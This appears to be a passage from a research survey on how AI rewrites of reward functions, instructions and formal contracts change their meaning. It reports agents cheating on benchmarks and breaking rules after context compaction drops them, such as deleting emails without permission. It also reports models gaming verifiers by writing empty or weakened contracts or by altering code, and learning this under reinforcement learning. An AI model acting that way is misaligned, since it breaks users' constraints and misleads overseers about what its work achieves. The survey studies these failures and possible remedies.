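Under the rewrite, 501 answers tie for the best reward, and an optimiser may settle on any of them. If it always chooses the wrong one, it gets the full reward under the rewrite but none under the original, which is the largest loss possible on this task.

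The regret bound still holds. A policy that always gives the same answer gives it 1,000 times as often as the coverage distribution samples it, so K is 1,000. With ‖R‖ = 0.71 and γ = 0, the bound is 16 × 1,000 × 0.71 × 0.0316, or about 358. No policy can lose more than 1, so the bound does not narrow the range of possible losses.

With more possible answers, the distance gets smaller and the bound gets worse:

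| Possible answers | Distance | K | Regret bound | Actual worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 113 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 358 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 11,314 | 1 |

A small distance therefore can't certify that a rewrite handles edge cases correctly. The distance is an average over the sample, but an optimiser can concentrate on answers that are rare in it. If we gave the faulty answer half the weight in the comparison, the distance would rise to 0.58, but we would need to have found the fault already to know which answer to weight.

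The pass-rate pair gives the same numbers in a realistic setting. If a model solves a task half the time and stops the tests from loading once in 1,000 attempts, the distance between f and g over its attempts is again about 0.03. On the hard task from the earlier example, which the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, the distance is 0.59, because g gives reward mostly for empty results. Computing the distance separately for each task can therefore give a useful warning, but pooling equal numbers of attempts from the two tasks lowers it to 0.04.

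Measuring the hard task separately can also leave the correlation undefined. A sample of 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no solutions, in which case f gives every attempt a mark of 0 and the standard deviation of those marks is 0. A program that replaced the undefined correlation with a distance of 0 would report a perfect match.

### STARC, DARD and sparse data

Skalse and colleagues set a stricter standard than EPIC's. Two reward functions count as the same only if they rank all policies, including bad ones, in the same order. The ranking of bad policies matters because training often stops well short of the best policy. Skalse and colleagues also treat one more kind of change as harmless. If pressing a button leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 for the first and 0 for the second is equivalent to 5 for both, since only the average affects a policy's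 expected return.

Their method, standardised reward comparison (STARC), is a family of distances that each remove shaping and this kind of redistribution from both rewards, rescale them to a standard size, and measure the gap between them. A convenient way to do the first step is to choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, then subtract the current state's expected future return under that policy from the reward and add the next state's discounted expected return.

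STARC metrics bound the possible loss of original reward from both above and below. If the STARC distance between the original reward function and its rewrite is small, switching from any policy to one that the rewrite ranks at least as high can lose only a small amount of the original reward, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, some such switch loses a lot. EPIC has no such lower bound, because it can give a positive distance to two reward functions that order all policies identically in every environment. Its upper bound also depends on the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the total reward barely differs between policies.

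On 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small artificial environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, while the STARC distance most comparable to EPIC reached 0.856. The distance estimates were less convincing in a simulated robot-arm task. Two equivalent rewards should have had a distance of 0 but got about 0.9, compared with 1.4 for a random reward and 1.7 for a reversed one. The distances were in the right order, but nobody could have set a threshold for "same" in advance.

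STARC doesn't automatically solve the 1,000-answer problem. The usual root-mean-square distance is about 0.06 in that example, so the constant in the guarantee has to be at least 16, or at least 500 with a million answers. STARC also permits a distance based on the largest single difference. The one wrong answer then gives a distance of about 2, the maximum, but only if the comparison includes that answer.

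*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) addresses a different weakness: EPIC's canonical form averages over randomly paired states, so it includes impossible moves, such as jumping from one end of a maze to the other, for which a learned reward function may give meaningless values. The paper's distance, DARD, uses knowledge of how the environment works to average mostly over states that can follow one another. Skalse and colleagues object that impossible moves can still affect the result and that DARD has no regret bound.

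A related problem arises when most transitions are missing from the data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 pairings of a start and an end square, though an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's usual estimate divides by the expected number of transitions, so it doesn't remove all the shaping when some are missing. In a small test where all the canonical values should have been equal, their standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

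Their own distance, SRRD, adds four more averages to the canonical form, chosen so that shaping cancels out using mostly transitions in the data. In one test, they used the distances to work out which agent a reward function came from. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. SRRD is therefore better at recognising that two rewards are the same, so it raises fewer false alarms. It doesn't help find rare differences, because a transition that nobody sampled still can't affect the correlation.

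### What the distances need, and whether anyone uses them on AI-written rewards

All four measures need the values of both reward functions on the same transitions. They differ in what else they require:

| Distance | Also needs | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Reward values for randomly paired states, even impossible moves | Yes, for best policies |
| DARD | A model of which states follow which | None published |
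| STARC | Samples from the environment and estimates of future return | Yes, for all policies, plus a lower bound |
| SRRD | Observed transitions and the states that follow them | Yes |

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends measuring the distance between reward functions when the true rewards are available. They rarely are when a system has to learn what people want, but when an AI rewrites a reward function, the original is normally still available for comparison.

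The closest use of EPIC distance on AI-written rewards compares them with a benchmark's reference rewards rather than with their originals. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote reward functions for simulated robots using four automated design methods, including Eureka. The researchers measured the distance between the best reward from each round and the reference reward, which the model never saw. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance was 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over further rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

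Distance was also nearly uncorrelated with benchmark score, at −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simpler simulated robots. One likely reason is that EPIC is designed to ignore shaping, which a learner with limited training time depends on. The sampled transitions also came from competent policies, and Mirage looked almost perfect under that kind of coverage. The reference rewards had faults too. On a separate walking task, a scripted robot earned a high reference reward by hopping while facing backwards.

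Other recent work applies EPIC to rewards computed by neural networks. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to check vision-language models that score a robot's progress, and *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a reward model to minimise EPIC distance. None of these papers compares a reward function with a rewrite that was supposed to preserve it.

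The distances could already have a modest use in avoiding redundant training runs. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that Eureka often writes several reward functions in one round that look different but mean the same. Each requires a full training run, and a distance near 0 between two of them would be reason enough to skip one.

For a rewritten grader, the largest difference from the original is more informative than the average difference. If the grader marks single answers, two answers with different original marks are enough to work out a and b. The new mark for every other answer should then equal ar + b, where r is the original mark. Any mismatch is a change in meaning, however rare it is.

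## How instructions in plain language change when AI edits or summarises them

A plain-language instruction produces no scores to compare, so a reader has to spot any change in its meaning. This is hard because a model's rewritten sentence is usually still grammatical and sensible after its meaning shifts. A strong model editing a text mostly distorts what it keeps, while a model summarising one mostly leaves things out. AI agents now summarise their own instructions, sometimes dozens of times during one task.

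### How a fluent sentence can change what it requires

Ahir (2026) describes *IDRAAK*, a system for checking translations of technical requirements, and gives the example of "shall respond within 50 milliseconds" becoming "should respond within 50 microseconds". The new sentence is as fluent as the old one, but it changes an obligation ("shall") to a recommendation ("should") and makes the time limit a thousand times shorter.

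Ahir calls such changes semantic drift and sorts them into 15 types. They cover numbers, units, thresholds, timing, polarity (whether a sentence is positive or negative), modality (how strong an obligation is), conditions, exceptions, scope, entities, relations, terminology and references, as well as plain omissions and additions. Here are invented examples of the types that matter most in instructions to an AI agent:

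| What changes | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Keep backups for 90 days. | Keep backups for 30 days. | The agent may delete a backup on day 31. |
| Polarity | Do not restart the server while users are logged in. | Restart the server while users are logged in. | The agent must do what it was forbidden to do. |
| Modality | You must ask before sending an email. | You should ask before sending an email. | Asking becomes optional. |
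| Exception | Delete the test accounts, except the demo account. | Delete the test accounts. | The demo account disappears too. |
| Scope | You may edit files in the test folder. | You may edit files. | Every file is open to editing. |
| Condition | Send the contract once the lawyers approve it. | The contract is approved and ready to send. | The agent no longer waits for the lawyers. |
| Threshold | Report expenses of $100 or more. | Report expenses over $100. | An expense of exactly $100 goes unreported. |

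In the condition row, a rule has turned into a fact. This is an easy mistake to make in a summary, which is supposed to describe how things stand. It is also hard to catch, because a later reader who is told that the lawyers have approved the contract, rather than that their approval is required, has no reason to check.

Losing an exception can make a rule looser or stricter. The instruction about test accounts leads to more deletion without its exception. But if "never share customer data, except with the fraud team" loses its exception, the fraud team can't do its job. The threshold row and the earlier example of the merge rule for a change with no reviewers are both edge cases where near-identical formulas give different results.

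Ahir tested ways of detecting drift on 300 synthetic requirements, with 748 altered versions and 142 harmless paraphrases. Changes of polarity and modality were the most common, but only because the program that made the alterations made more of them, so the counts are not evidence of which mistakes AI models make most often.

One method was a program that picks out fields such as the number, the unit and the strength of the obligation, and compares them. On the technical requirements, it had an F1 score, a combined measure of missed changes and false alarms, of 0.898. Most of the pairs were different, so a program that called every pair different would have scored slightly higher, about 0.91. On everyday sentences from another collection, the field-by-field program scored 0.012 because it missed nearly every difference. The categories are useful to a person reviewing a rewrite, but a simple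 program can't reliably apply them outside the formulaic language of requirements.

### Edits that were supposed to fix only the grammar

People often ask a model to tidy a text without changing its content. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for five kinds of revision, including minimal edits and grammar-only corrections.

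One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar-only edit, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the comparison, so the reason now counts against the conclusion. The model also removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. In Ahir's terms, this one sentence contains a change of polarity, a change of modality and an addition.

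Abdulhai and colleagues measured the changes across all the essays using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The models' revisions moved the essays much further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. This was true even of minimal edits.

These distances don't show how many claims changed, because embeddings also reflect style and vocabulary. The expert's comments may have contributed to the changes too, since some concerned claims and evidence, and the models received them even when asked to correct only the grammar. Such comments might explain an added point about efficiency, but they probably don't explain a reversed comparison.

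Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use of a model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants with access chose how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may simply have relied on it more.

### Editing a document and then undoing the edit

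An essay has no single correct revision, which makes errors hard to count. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by using edits that a second instruction can undo. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, the model has to merge those files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes in either step, the result matches the original, so nobody has to write a reference answer.

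Write s for the original document, t for the edited version and s′ for the version that comes back. One round trip is

s → t → s′,

and the score is the similarity of s and s′, from 0 to 100%. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, but changing it to 800 g costs a lot.

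Each test chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, on documents of a few thousand tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads). The model also received related documents that it didn't need. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
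| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. A short test is a poor guide to performance on a long job, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

Python files were the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models still scoring at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields, and models generally did worse on natural-language documents such as recipes and fiction than on code. A model's reliability with Python is therefore little reason to trust it equally with a written policy.

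Most documents deteriorated in sudden drops, although the averages suggest a slow, steady decline. A model would often complete several round trips almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large losses account for about 80% of the total damage, so a user who finds the first few edits clean could easily stop checking too early. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly corrupted the content they kept, which is harder to spot because nothing is missing.

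Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. The four OpenAI models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools for reading and writing files and running code scored 6 points lower on average than without them. The tools were basic, though, and a better agent might do more with them.

The round-trip method relies on errors in the two directions not cancelling out. If a model is told to convert a ledger from dollars to euros and then back, and uses the same wrong exchange rate both times, it recovers the original ledger and gets a perfect score, although every amount in the euro version was wrong. Laban and colleagues consider exact cancellation very unlikely because models' outputs vary from run to run. This argument is convincing for slips, such as a skipped line, but less so for a misunderstanding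 that the model repeats in every session.

The score also doesn't show whether the model damaged the document while making the edit or while undoing it, and most users would never ask a model to undo an edit. Some scores are probably too high, because a half-finished edit can be easier to undo than a complete one. When GPT-5.4 judged 12,409 sampled steps, it rated about one in six as only partly carried out.

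DELEGATE-52 tests only reversible edits, so it leaves out simplifying and summarising, two of the most common reasons to have a model rewrite an instruction. It is good evidence that repeated editing damages documents, but it doesn't measure how often a single simplification changes a rule. Its results are also limited to models available in early 2026. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so the 25% loss may well overstate the problem for newer models.

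### How an agent continues from a summary

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent working on a long task eventually fills it with the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of its tools, such as the contents of files. Most agents deal with this through context compaction, in which a model replaces the long history with a shorter summary. According to Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other widely used agents work broadly like this:

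1. The agent adds each message, reply and tool result to its history.
2. When the history reaches a set limit, for example 95% of the context window, the agent compacts it, usually by having a model write a summary.
3. The agent continues from the summary and whatever arrives afterwards.
4. When the context fills up again, the model summarises the old summary together with the newer material.

Agents often keep the full history on disk, but the model no longer works from it. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that summarising a history of 800,000 tokens down to 100,000 afresh for each question would take Claude Fable 5 about 26 minutes and cost $13 each time.

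When summarising, the model has to decide what to keep before it knows what the user will ask next. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a known problem in communication theory, in which one person sends a single message of limited length and another has to answer a question using only that message. The model can easily leave out an instruction that applies only to some later situation. Because each summary builds on the last, an omitted instruction will usually stay lost unless someone repeats it.

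Prompts for summaries often focus on progress. In one standard prompt, Anthropic asks for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention rules. The prompt in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.

### Lost instructions and what agents do without them

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it "Don't act until I tell you to". At 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced the agent's history. A scripted user then sent a message such as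 "continue", which did not give permission to delete anything.

Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary produced by compaction kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%).

The summary could also change the task itself. In one session, "suggest deletions" became a task to delete promotional and spam emails. This may be why repeating the original instruction straight after compaction only reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The agent had the rule again, but in some cases it probably also had a summary that described deleting as its job.

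Wang and colleagues call such instructions side constraints. A side constraint governs how an agent does a task and stays in force until the user changes it or it no longer applies. Removing it doesn't change the task's goal, which may be why a model drops it so easily when preserving progress.

A larger test used 15 different side constraints, inserted into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. On average, the summaries and other shortened histories kept 17% of them. Retention with GPT-5.4 mini ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the kind of session and the summary prompt. Retention was much higher when the original history was short. In tool-using sessions, it reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew towards 100,000. Most methods also kept instructions better when the instructions came near the end of the history.

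The chats are a somewhat unfair test, because each one joined about 128 separate conversations. It might be reasonable for a model to drop an instruction from the first conversation by the time it reaches the last. But the research sessions were single, continuous tasks, and their instructions disappeared too. Wang and colleagues also examined 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, and the coding sessions in which agents worked on those problems. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

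In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their history is compacted. Chen gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do what it prohibited. Seven models never broke the rules when they could see the full history. After one compaction they did what was prohibited 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule.

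The best evidence that the missing rule causes the violations comes from a controlled comparison with one of the models, GLM-5.1. It never broke the rule when given a long, uncompressed history, so length alone wasn't the problem. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, but never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

The choice of model for writing the summary also mattered more than the choice of model for the agent. The table shows how often agents broke company rules with each combination, based on 15 runs per cell:

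| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek agent | GLM agent | Claude agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 looks careful when it works from its own summaries but not from other models' summaries. Testing how well a model follows instructions therefore does little to predict how it will behave after another model has summarised those instructions.

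Violations rose most for rules specific to one company, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write in English, going from 0% to 50%. For general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, they rose by only 6 percentage points, presumably because models avoid such actions even without a rule. A test using only obvious dangers would therefore miss most of the problem.

The rates depend on the summary's length limit. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Chen deliberately used tight limits, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for agents in general.

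### Why task scores can stay the same

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that agents often don't do badly on long tasks, even though summaries lose so much. They started compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, so for some models the number of summaries per run ranged from one or two to more than 15. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed on tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on the research papers with the earliest compaction, compared with about 0.60 when compaction started later.

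Summaries in the same runs left out many of the rules. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. It must not copy the original, use the internet or submit a wrapper around the original program. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Some of that increase may be because models that summarise more often contribute more of the later summaries.

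Although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

Both findings can be true because a benchmark usually scores the finished product. An agent that forgets part of its progress can reread the files it has written, which also show much of what it is trying to build. But a ban on using the internet exists only in the conversation. If the agent forgets the ban, the program can still pass every test, and using the internet might even make passing easier.

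Losing a rule also doesn't mean the agent will break it. Some agents in these runs cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating could even have caused the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in its summary.

In real coding sessions too, summaries lost a larger share of the instructions about how to work than of those about what to build. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions between people and a coding agent, and used a model to find 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about features to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

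The overall retention rate of 81% is much higher than the 17% and 28.6% that Wang and colleagues report, and much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. More than a third of the instructions in the real sessions described features, which summaries rarely lose, while Wang and colleagues counted only constraints. But summaries of the real sessions still kept about 64% of the instructions about ways of working and things to leave alone. The remaining gap may come from differences in the models, the prompts or the length of the sessions. The models differed so much on the three ProgramBench rules that no single rate would describe compaction in general.

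### Keeping constraints outside the summary

Summaries can also distort a constraint without dropping it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file, `a.py`, and leave `b.py` untouched. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function from everywhere. The agent did so, and the code broke. Such distortions were less common than pure omissions, which made up about 90% of the summary failures in the study.

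The Slipstream system checks a summary before the agent relies on it. While one model writes the summary, the agent takes a few more steps using the full history. A second model then checks whether the summary contains what those steps needed, and the system corrects it if it doesn't. In the example, the agent with the full history would next have left `b.py` alone and started testing, which would have exposed the mistake.

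This works well for information that the agent needs soon. In the tests, 88% to 100% of the errors that showed up in the agent's behaviour did so within three steps. But a ban on sending emails might not matter for another 200 steps, and nothing the agent does before then would reveal that the ban was missing.

A more direct solution is to store constraints outside the summary and add them back after each compaction. These are the measured effects of that and several other remedies:

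| Remedy | Measured effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce the instruction with "This is an important constraint" | Retention rose from 9% to 22% with one summary prompt and from 24% to 38% with another | Wang and colleagues |
| Tell the summarising model to keep every user constraint | Retention improved but stayed below 40% in long chats | Wang and colleagues |
| Keep a separate list of constraints and add it after the summary | Agents chose the permitted action 93–96% of the time, up from about 54% | Wang and colleagues |
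| Put the original rule back after each compaction | Violations fell from 30% to 0% | Chen |
| Check the summary against the agent's next steps | Task accuracy rose by up to 8.8 points | Chen and colleagues |

The 54% in the third row is only four percentage points above random guessing, which would have scored 50% because the test offered two actions.

Unlike the first two remedies, the next two don't depend on the summarising model to keep the instruction, and they work much better. Putting a rule back took only about 47 tokens in Chen's tests, so there is little reason to summarise it to save space. Rules in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many agents preserve during compaction, were equally safe, with no increase in violations. This is simple for a company that writes its rules in advance, but it doesn't cover an instruction that a user gives partway through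 a session.

Something has to recognise which sentences in a user's messages are constraints. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each message and add any constraints it found to a list. The list contained between 90% and 95% of the constraints in the messages. The small model does better than a summariser, probably because it has a single task and reads one message at a time, without 100,000 tokens of other material.

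An AI that extracts a user's instructions into a list can still miss a constraint or word it badly, because extracting an instruction also involves rewriting it. Copying the user's exact words would avoid the bad wording, but those words may lose their meaning without the surrounding conversation. For example, "Leave that one alone" is useless in a list unless the entry also records what "that one" was.

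Chen also reports conditions in which the simple version of putting rules back fails. One difficulty is that constraints expire. Once the user of the inbox agent has approved the deletions, "Don't act until I tell you to" should no longer block them. If the list keeps the instruction but not the approval, the agent may refuse to do what the user has just allowed. If a model removes old entries, it has to judge how far the approval extends, and it could mistake permission to delete ten emails for permission to delete any email.

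## How formal specifications become weaker or empty, and how to check them

A verifier can prove that a program meets a formal contract, which it cannot do for a plain-language instruction. But this proof does not protect against a rewrite that weakens the contract, because the verifier checks the program against the current version, which is easier to meet than the original. In the extreme case, the postcondition is `ensures true`, which every program meets.

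### Why a proof survives weakening

As before, write P(x) for the precondition and Q(x, y) for the postcondition. For a program p, the verifier proves that

Q(x, p(x)) is true for every x for which P(x) is true.

Weakening a contract makes its precondition P true for fewer inputs or its postcondition Q true for more outputs. The old proof covers every case that remains, so weakening never makes a proven claim false. Rerunning the verifier after each edit will therefore flag some strengthened contracts, because strengthening can make the proof fail, but it will hardly ever flag a weakened one.

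Automatic repair also tends to weaken specifications. Many systems show a model the verifier's error messages and ask for a corrected contract. If the verifier can't prove a clause, the model can remove the error by deleting the clause. Houdini, a conventional tool without a language model, is designed to work by deletion. It starts with a large set of clauses made from templates and deletes every one that the verifier refutes. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) compared Houdini with several ways of prompting language models on 120 Java methods. Judged only by whether the contract passed the verifier, Houdini did best, succeeding on 94.2% of the methods, compared with 68.3% for the best combination of prompt and model.

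Misu and colleagues then examined the 14,936 verified contracts from all their runs, about 95% of which came from language models. They found that 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition. In 1,888 of these, the output was just the original Java method, with no contract. In another 840 verified contracts, the model had changed the code, so the verifier had proved something about a different program.

Missing postconditions affected about a third of the verified contracts from two families of prompts but only 2.6% from another family. The six models varied in age and strength, from CodeLlama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so 22.7% isn't a rate for current models.

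### A contract that is too weak and too strict at once

A contract with no postcondition is at least easy to spot. Misu and colleagues give a less obvious example, a method called `changeCase` that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote this contract for it:

`requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';`

`ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');`

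The precondition limits the contract to characters between `A` and `z` in the computer's character order. The postcondition requires a capital letter as the result whenever the input is a lowercase letter. The verifier accepts the contract, which permits the following:

| Input | Correct result | Results the contract permits |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | `A` | Any capital letter |
| `B` | `b` | Any character |
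| `+` | `+` | Any character, because the precondition excludes `+` |

A method that returned `Q` for every input would also meet this contract.

The postcondition needs to be stricter, so that it specifies the exact result for every input, and the precondition needs to be looser to allow `+`, which the method handles correctly.

A single quality score can't convey this. One existing score plants small faults in the method's code and counts how many of the faulty versions fail verification. With 33 faulty versions of `changeCase`, the results were:

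| Contract | Faulty versions that failed |
|---|---|
| `ensures true` | 9% |
| The model's contract | 36% |
| The model's contract without its precondition | 39% |
| An exact postcondition for every case | 94% |

Removing the precondition fixes one of the two defects but raises the score by only one faulty version out of 33. That version failed for an unrelated reason, because the verifier couldn't prove a range check in the faulty code. The same kind of failure explains why `ensures true` scores above zero. Two of the faulty versions behave exactly like the original, so no correct contract can reach 100%.

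Misu and colleagues replace this score with four, one for each cell of this table:

| Clause | Should accept | Should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Inputs on which the method works | Inputs on which it fails |
| Postcondition | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |

A low score then shows which clause to repair and in which direction. The test used five correct input-output pairs for each contract, with up to five wrong outputs for each input. Only 35.6% of the verified contracts accepted most of the correct outputs and rejected most of the wrong ones. This figure is approximate because the automatic verdict agreed with two human raters on only 67 of 100 contracts.

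### Rewriting an existing contract and writing one from prose

In those experiments, the models wrote contracts for code that had none. The best evidence on how often models change existing contracts comes from *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026). VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages, and it needs many helper annotations besides the contract. The researchers gave three models 303 C functions and asked for versions that VeriFast could verify. Each function came in three forms, with its intended behaviour described in prose comments, in a formal contract, or in a fuller formal contract that included details such as the limits on integers.

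The researchers then compared each contract in the output with the behaviour described in the input:

| Input | Equivalent | Strengthened | Weakened | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Formal contract | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Fuller formal contract | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |

Models weakened the specification in 12.5% of cases when they started from prose, and in 2 of 1,818 cases when they started from a formal contract. A formal contract leaves little to interpret, and a model can preserve it by copying it. Most of the "other" cases were contracts that the model had duplicated or left out.

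The result is encouraging for formal rewrites, but it probably understates the risk when someone explicitly asks a model to rewrite a contract. These models had to add annotations around the contract, so they could copy the contract itself unchanged. A model asked to make it shorter or clearer can't do that.

The prose row is less certain than the others. The coders' agreement across the study was only fair (Cohen's kappa was 0.38), and they disagreed more than 275 times about the outputs from prose because the descriptions were ambiguous. The models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) were also fairly old, and they resolved the ambiguity differently. Across all three forms of input, Gemini strengthened 72 contracts and weakened 17, while GPT-4o strengthened 44 and weakened 56.

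The models also changed the program in 9.0% of the outputs, so a result can be unfaithful even when its contract is faithful. In more than half of these outputs, the change caused a compiler error, which is easy to notice. But 102 outputs contained small edits that changed the program's meaning, such as an added or deleted `if` statement.

Newer models still make many mistakes when they write contracts from prose. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The models had to turn each problem into a contract for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. A contract counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models succeeded on only 21.5% to 25.5%, partly because many of their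 contracts didn't compile.

In one problem, the program receives a range of whole numbers and has to split them into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a contract that required only that the numbers in each pair not both be even. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the contract accepted the pair (3, 6), although both numbers are divisible by 3.

In another problem, the program has to choose four sticks that form a rectangle and minimise P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function that compared two rectangles on this measure but never used it in the postcondition. The contract therefore accepted any rectangle that the sticks could form. A reviewer who skimmed the file would see the helper function and might well assume that the contract enforced the minimisation.

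Contracts can also be too strict. In one problem, the task is to count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie inside a set of circles. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated postcondition that sorted and merged horizontal intervals, and it rejected correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 got the problem right with a simpler description that counted points column by column.

These failures don't usually mean that the model misunderstood the problem. Of the 187 problems where GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong contract and Agarwal and colleagues could also test its ordinary code, the code was correct for 153. A program needs to find only one acceptable answer, whereas a contract has to separate all acceptable answers from all others. The model was also inconsistent across three runs, solving 75.6% of the problems at least once but only 34.8% every time.

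Rewriting a contract through prose, as the reengineering pipeline from the first section does, carries the higher of these two risks. Rewriting one formal text directly into another avoids the step where most of the weakening occurred.

### When the verifier gives the reward

If a verifier accepts weak contracts, a model that earns reward for passing the verifier can learn to write them. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, observed this in models that add Dafny contracts to existing code. They first trained each model on examples and then continued with reinforcement learning. One version earned reward when its output compiled and passed the verifier. Another earned additional reward when its contract was at least as strong as a reference contract:

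| Model size | Training | Passed the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Examples only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Reward for passing | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Added reward for strength | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion | Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion | Reward for passing | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion | Added reward for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

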